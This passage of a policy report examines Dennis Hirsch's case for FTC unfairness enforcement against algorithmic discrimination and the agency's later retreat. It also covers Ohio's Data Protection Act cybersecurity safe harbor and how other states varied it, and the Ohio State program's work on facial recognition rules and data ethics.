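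Hirsch replies that unfairness cases would reinforce the civil rights laws, not conflict with them. Upturn (2022), a group that works on technology and justice, told the FTC that those laws often don't reach companies that play a part in discrimination. Selbst and Barocas argue in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* that the FTC can reach more kinds of business, harm and practice than discrimination law can. These are good reasons to want the FTC to have the power, but they are weaker evidence that Congress granted it. The best evidence for that is the statute's wording. Denying someone a loan because of race is an injury that the person cannot avoid, and the three conditions do not exclude it.

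Defenders of consent worry instead that officials will forbid bargains people would gladly make. A careful driver, for example, may want to let an insurer track her car in return for a discount. Hirsch discusses a compromise by Mark MacCarthy, who would prohibit some uses of data, allow others for the public benefit, and require notice and affirmative consent for those in between. Hirsch would instead apply the cost-benefit test to every use that injures privacy or equality, because he thinks a choice made without understanding does little for autonomy. That reasoning is convincing for Target's shoppers but less so for the driver, who knows what the insurer wants and what she gets for it. The second condition could still allow her bargain, since she can avoid the tracking by refusing the discount.

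Cost-benefit weighing may also permit serious harm to a minority. Suppose a lender with 100,000 customers cuts the credit of 1,000 of them, costing each $500, and passes on $10 in savings to each of the others. The gains total $990,000 and the losses $500,000, so the practice would pass a cost-benefit test even if all 1,000 customers belonged to one racial group.

Hirsch would answer that civil rights law is one of the policies the FTC considers, but the statute limits how much weight the FTC can give it. The FTC could more usefully ask whether the lender could get most of the savings in a less harmful way. If so, the practice itself would add little benefit. TechFreedom and the International Center for Law & Economics argue in the companies' favor that better predictions can replace cruder judgments about people, including prejudiced ones. A lender that can see who pays their bills has less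 reason to rely on a neighborhood or a surname. That is a reason to test each model, and it weakens the case for banning whole categories of prediction.

### Rival proposals

Hirsch compares his solution with several others that also look beyond individual control. Jack Balkin proposes treating companies that hold people's data as information fiduciaries, with duties of care and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. A loyal company would not use a customer's counseling against her. But a lender's interests differ from a borrower's, and a duty of loyalty that prevented the lender from considering the borrower's risk would be hard to reconcile with lending.

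Danielle Citron's technological due process would give people procedural protections, including notice and a chance to challenge the result, when automated systems make decisions about them. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz take a similar approach to companies' predictions in *Big Data and Due Process*. Such procedures are good at catching errors, but they would not have helped a CompuCredit customer who had paid a marriage counselor, because the record was correct and her objection was to the rule.

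The main advantage of the unfairness test over due process is that it deals with the rule itself. Hirsch also stresses that the FTC already has this power and needs no new legislation to use it, although a drawback is that the agency can also stop using it without any change in the law.

### The Algorithmic Fairness Act and the FTC's change of course

Hirsch has testified about AI law to a Senate subcommittee and to the FTC, and his university profile describes the 2020 article as one of the inspirations for a US Senate bill, the Algorithmic Fairness Act (S. 5052). According to Senator Chris Coons' *Sen. Coons introduces legislation to ensure consumers are treated fairly by algorithms* (2020), the bill would have required the FTC to apply its unfairness standard to algorithms that decide who gets education, jobs, housing, health care and similar opportunities. It would also have added a form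 of due process to Hirsch's approach by requiring companies to keep an audit trail for each decision, notify the people affected and let them correct the data.

Coons introduced it on December 17, 2020, and it expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2021. A later bill with related aims, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, had five Democratic sponsors and went to the Senate Commerce Committee in December 2025, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025).

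The FTC came closest to Hirsch's proposal without a new law in December 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, and in one case they searched an eleven-year-old girl. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The case fits Hirsch's argument well, because shoppers had no practical way to avoid a system they didn't know about. But because the case was settled, the legal theory was not tested in court.

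In April 2024 the FTC joined other agencies in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which affirmed that existing laws apply to automated systems. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The FTC canceled its settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The agency had concluded that the settlement unduly burdened AI innovation, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*.

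At a hearing in April 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would not act as a "general AI regulator" unless Congress authorized it. Its priorities were fraud, misrepresentation and harm to children, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). The FTC still relies on unfairness in recent data security cases, even where it cannot quantify the injury exactly, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC’s “Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits” Workshop*.

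In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the agency would act against companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones. The FTC would mainly treat this as deception, so a case would depend largely on what the company tells its users, as the CompuCredit case did. The FTC also argued that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example. Colorado had already repealed those rules, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

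The FTC gave up disparate-impact cases in early August (Appel 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). It argued that it has no authority over discrimination without discriminatory intent, and that disparate-impact cases effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. This weakens part of Hirsch's legal argument. In 2015 he could point out that the FTC had never clearly disclaimed authority over harmful uses of big data. That mattered because the Supreme Court had once held such disclaimers against another agency. A future commission that wanted to bring disparate-impact cases would have to explain why this one was wrong.

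The rest of his argument still holds legally, though the current FTC shows little interest in using it. A false accusation based on facial recognition injures a shopper of any race, and CompuCredit's counseling rule could be unfair even if it affected every group equally. Disparate-impact claims also remain available under other laws. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, fourteen state attorneys general say that neither the president nor a federal agency can repeal those protections, and that the states will continue to enforce them.

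## Ohio's Data Protection Act and the program's work on state policy

To encourage good cybersecurity, Ohio's Data Protection Act, Senate Bill 220 of 2018, protects a company from some lawsuits over a data breach if it had a good cybersecurity program when the breach happened. The act grew out of CyberOhio, an initiative of Mike DeWine, then the state's attorney general, according to Burgess (2018) in *Ohio's Data Protection Act*. Governor John Kasich signed it in early August, and it took effect on November 2. The Program on Data and Governance analyzed the act in a March 2019 white paper.

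### How the defense works

The act rewards qualifying companies with an affirmative defense, a ground that defeats a legal claim if the defendant proves it. The defense applies to torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. A customer might claim, for example, that a company's failure to take reasonable security measures led to a data breach. To qualify for the defense under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the chapter that contains the act, the company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework.

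The act lists general frameworks that any company can use: the Cybersecurity Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST's more detailed publications 800-171 and 800-53, the Critical Security Controls of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), the international ISO/IEC 27000 standards, and FedRAMP, the federal government's scheme for assessing cloud services. A hospital or bank can rely on the federal security rules for its industry. The payment card industry's standard counts only in combination with one of the general frameworks. When a framework changes, the company has a year to comply with the new version.

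The right scale for a company's cybersecurity program depends on its size and complexity, the nature of its activities, the sensitivity of the information, the cost and availability of security tools, and its resources. The act defines a business broadly enough to include nonprofits and state universities, so Ohio State itself could use the defense.

The act sets no minimum standard for security. A company can ignore it without breaking the law, but must then defend any lawsuit without the defense the act provides. The act does not give customers a new right to sue or affect claims for breach of contract, and it does not protect companies from FTC unfairness cases like the one against Wyndham. A separate chapter requires insurers to have a security program, and those that satisfy it get a similar defense under the Ohio Revised Code's *Affirmative defense*.

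### What a company would have to prove

Suppose a distributor in Dayton has 300 employees and holds the names and bank account details of 40,000 customers. Its written cybersecurity program follows the CIS controls. An attacker logs in with a former employee's password and copies the customer file, and the customers sue for negligence in an Ohio court.

To use the defense, the distributor has to prove that its program met the standard. Producing the document is easy, but the distributor also has to show that it kept the program current. If CIS had published a revision 18 months before the breach, the distributor's one-year deadline to adopt it would have passed six months before the attacker got in.

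The two sides would then argue about scale. The distributor, which had nobody watching its network at night, could say that doing so cost too much for a company of its size. The customers could answer that bank details are sensitive enough to justify the expense. The act lists both considerations but doesn't rank them.

The distributor may have the most trouble proving that it complied with its own program. Staff were required to close an account on the day an employee left, but this account stayed open for five months. If a court read "comply" strictly, the distributor would lose its defense over one forgotten account. Other companies would lose it in many of the cases where they needed it, because breaches often start with someone failing to follow a rule. A court might reasonably ask instead whether this was an isolated lapse or the company's usual practice.

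The defense also depends on the kind of information stolen. The act distinguishes personal information, such as a name linked to a bank account, from "restricted information", meaning other details that could identify people and expose them to fraud. A business whose security program protects only personal information has no defense under the act if restricted information is stolen.

Most of these are disputes of fact, which a judge is unlikely to settle before both sides have gathered documents and hired experts. The distributor could therefore win and still pay much of the cost of a lawsuit. If it won, the customers would get nothing for negligence.

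### The white paper and the incentive

The program produced the paper *Promoting Better Cybersecurity* (2019) with the Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection at Cleveland State University's law school. The center's director, Brian Ray, co-wrote it. Cleveland State's entry for the paper also lists the Microsoft Trust Center in the publication series but doesn't describe Microsoft's role. The program called the paper the first comprehensive analysis of the act.

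A podcast about the paper, the Moritz College of Law's *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, presents the act as an "important opportunity" for companies and contrasts it with other states' reliance on requirements and penalties. It also raises open questions about whether the listed standards were protective enough, whether the defense would persuade companies to improve their security, how a company could qualify, and what would happen to lawsuits over breaches.

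As a hypothetical example, suppose a company faces a 5% chance each year of a breach lawsuit that would cost it $2 million, and the defense improves its chance of avoiding that cost by 20 percentage points. The defense is then worth $20,000 a year (0.05 × 0.20 × $2 million), far less than the salary of one security specialist. That might be enough incentive for a company that already meets most of a framework to meet the rest, but it would hardly pay for a new security program.

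The incentive is weaker still for hospitals and banks, because federal law already requires them to follow the security rules that earn the defense. The act mostly rewards them for compliance that was already required, though it could encourage them to comply more carefully.

How companies could qualify under the act was still unsettled in 2022. Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick* reported that CIS and Ohio officials were discussing how to judge whether a company had made reasonable efforts to follow CIS's controls. Tony Sager, a senior vice president at CIS, said the law called for "a planned program of improvement". The text of the act is stricter. It requires a company to already conform reasonably to the framework and comply with its own program, so a court could find that a company relying on Sager's reading hadn't done enough.

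### Evidence since the act passed

Senator Bob Hackett, who co-sponsored the act, told Government Technology in 2022 that he knew of no case that had tested it. Two law firms' surveys of such laws, Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024) and Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025), also cite no ruling on the defense. The defense may still have discouraged some people from suing, as Hackett suggested, or helped companies settle for less, but neither effect would appear in a court's opinion.

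One Ohio case illustrates the act's limits. In *Tucker v. Marietta Area Health Care* (2023), patients sued a health system after a 2021 cyberattack in which a criminal probably obtained information on 216,478 people. A federal court dismissed the negligence and breach of contract claims but allowed others to proceed, including unjust enrichment, according to Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Ohio Allows Cyberattack Action to Proceed, But Trims Claims* (2023). Unjust enrichment, which means that the defendant unfairly kept a benefit, is not ordinarily a tort, so even a company with a perfect security program might have to fight that claim without the act's help.

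There is no good evidence on whether the act improved security. Sager said in 2022 that it was unclear how many companies had responded to laws of this kind. Shackelford, in *Reasonable Cybersecurity*, describes a survey of security practices among organizations in neighboring Indiana, which doesn't show what changed in Ohio. Counting Ohio breaches before and after 2018 wouldn't settle the question, because breaches nationwide rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, according to figures Quinn Emanuel cites. A useful study would check whether Ohio companies adopted the listed frameworks sooner than similar companies in states without such a law.

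### How other states changed the model

The act has been more influential with legislators. In Route Fifty's *States try incentive-based cybersecurity* (2022), Kirk Herath, whom Governor DeWine appointed as Ohio's cybersecurity adviser, called Utah's law essentially a "carbon copy" of Ohio's. The two law firms' surveys show that the laws in Utah and other states differ from Ohio's more than "carbon copy" implies.

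| State | Year | Main differences from Ohio's act |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2021 | Covers some claims outside tort and claims over a poor response to a breach; accepts a company's own reasonable program; excludes companies that knew of a threat and didn't act in time |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Blocks only punitive damages; excludes gross negligence and willful misconduct; allows six months to adopt a revised framework |
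| Iowa | 2023 | Requires a company to spend at least its "maximum probable loss" on security |
| Oklahoma | 2023 | Protects only hospitals |
| Tennessee | 2024 | Blocks class actions unless the company was grossly negligent or acted willfully; requires no framework |
| Texas | 2025 | Protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees |

Utah's wording would help the Dayton distributor, because a company there only has to "reasonably" comply with its own program. The distributor would probably be worse off under Iowa's wording, which requires a company to spend as much on security as its maximum probable loss. Wilson Elser explains that this loss is the possible damage multiplied by its probability, so a company with a 10% chance of losing $50 million would have to spend $5 million. Quinn Emanuel expects this requirement to make the Iowa law much less useful.

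Tennessee departs furthest from Ohio's idea. Its law protects companies from class actions without requiring them to adopt any framework, so it gives them little reason to do more than avoid gross negligence. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024. West Virginia's governor supported the bill's aim but worried about its effect on claims against social media companies.

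### Who bears the cost of a breach

Connecticut chose its narrower protection after trial lawyers objected that a full defense would have "tipped the scales unfairly", as Senator Joan Hartley told Government Technology. Victims of a breach can face years of trouble, and the police rarely catch the thief, according to *Economic Justice via Public Insurance*, an article in the California Law Review. The company that lost the data may be the only party victims can sue. If it proves the defense, they bear the loss, although they had no say in how much the company spent on security.

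The act may also reward good records more than good security. CIS offers companies a method for documenting why they adopted or skipped a measure, and those documents would be valuable evidence. Companies that keep careful records are often careful about security too, but the records don't guarantee it.

Ray replied, at a 2022 conference that Route Fifty covered, that compliance is no "get-out-of-jail-free card" and only allows an organization to argue that it acted reasonably. He is right that a company can't qualify with a document it ignores, but he understates the effect of a successful defense, which defeats the whole tort claim. Some public officials who represent consumers also saw merit in the approach. CWAG's *Safe Harbor Working Paper* (2021), from a group of state attorneys general, described safe harbors as "worth exploring in detail".

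One could also reply that victims lose little, since a negligence claim can fail without the act, as it did in the Marietta case. But this weakens the argument for the incentive, because a defense is worth little to companies if they would have defeated the claims anyway. A more valuable defense takes more from people who would have won. Connecticut's version avoids the worst of this because victims can still recover their losses.

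California instead pressures companies through damages, which Wilson Elser gives as $100 to $750 per violation for each person affected. For the distributor's 40,000 customers, that would be $4 million to $30 million. Damages that large give companies a strong reason to prevent breaches by whatever means work best, but they could also bankrupt a mid-sized company over a single lapse.

### Facial recognition and other state work

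Hirsch also testified by invitation to the Ohio Senate's Judiciary Committee in October 2019 on digital platforms, competition and privacy. Bond explains in *Ohio State Senate Holds Antitrust Hearings* that the hearings concerned a possible update to the state's antitrust law. Antitrust authorities usually look for high prices, but this test is of little use when a company offers a free service in return for personal data. The update would have let them also consider control of data.

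He had joined Attorney General Dave Yost's task force on facial recognition the month before. Yost set it up after a review of the state's system found no evidence of misuse, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *AG’s Facial Recognition Task Force Releases Recommendations* (2020). The system let investigators compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of faces. The Ohio Attorney General's *Facial Recognition Task Force Report & Recommendations* (2020) made 13 recommendations. It proposed a moratorium on "live" recognition, such as scanning a crowd for matches, and recommended limiting database searches to trained staff at the state's Bureau of Criminal Investigation. Police would generally need reasonable suspicion that the person had committed a crime, with exceptions for emergencies and for people who couldn't identify themselves. The task force also favored adding newer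 driver's license photos, over the dissent of Senator John Eklund, who had chaired the antitrust hearings.

Ray and Hirsch (2020) discussed how the state would enforce such rules in *Appendix B* to that report. They wanted the state to log every search, including the facts that justified suspicion, and record whether it produced a lead, a charge or an acquittal. An official sufficiently independent of the Attorney General's office would conduct random annual audits, check for bias and publish the results. Agencies that broke the rules could lose access to the system, and serious cases could go to prosecutors. The Program on Data and Governance contributed a comparison of federal guidance with the policies of Indiana and Michigan, and suggested publishing statistics on complaints and audits.

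The task force endorsed monitoring, audits, enforcement and transparency in general terms but left most of the details for the Attorney General to consider. Yost said his office would probably adopt some of the recommendations, WVXU (2020) reported. The proposal was in one respect much stricter than the Data Protection Act, which requires no outside review of a company's security program until someone sues.

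The program has also studied how Ohio's main trial courts use algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk. According to the Program on Data and Governance's *Research Publications*, most judges trusted these tools to improve their judgments about risk, but about 60% considered their own judgment superior. The judges agreed that the tools should guide rather than dictate decisions, which matches recommended practice, but many lacked enough training. Outside Ohio, Hirsch spoke to a Wisconsin advisory committee on data privacy in 2020 and served as reporter for a Uniform Law Commission committee on employee and student privacy, according to the Moritz College of Law's *Dennis Hirsch*. The commission drafts model laws for states to adopt.

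### The Ohio Data Ethics Working Group

The program's Ohio Data Ethics Working Group tries to change companies' practices without changing the law. In Ohio State University's *Hirsch Provides Leadership to Ohio Data Ethics Working Group*, Hirsch calls it the only formal, statewide group of its kind that he knows of.

By the working group's third year, 2023–24, any employee of a member organization could attend the talks, but only a core of up to five people from each organization could join discussions of members' own problems. The Ohio Data Ethics Working Group (2025) lists talks on buying AI products and on new international standards, and one by Nationwide on a method that estimates people's race from their names and addresses. Companies can use such estimates to test for discrimination when they don't record race.

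A smaller project group met every two weeks to work out which uses of generative AI a company should review first. It collected definitions, listed possible uses and their risks, and compared existing ways of assessing them. This addresses a problem found in the program's company study, that a small central team could not examine every project. But the tools belong to the members, so outsiders can't readily use or test them. In his message for that year, Hirsch called Colorado's new AI law, which has since been cut back, a likely "harbinger of things to come".
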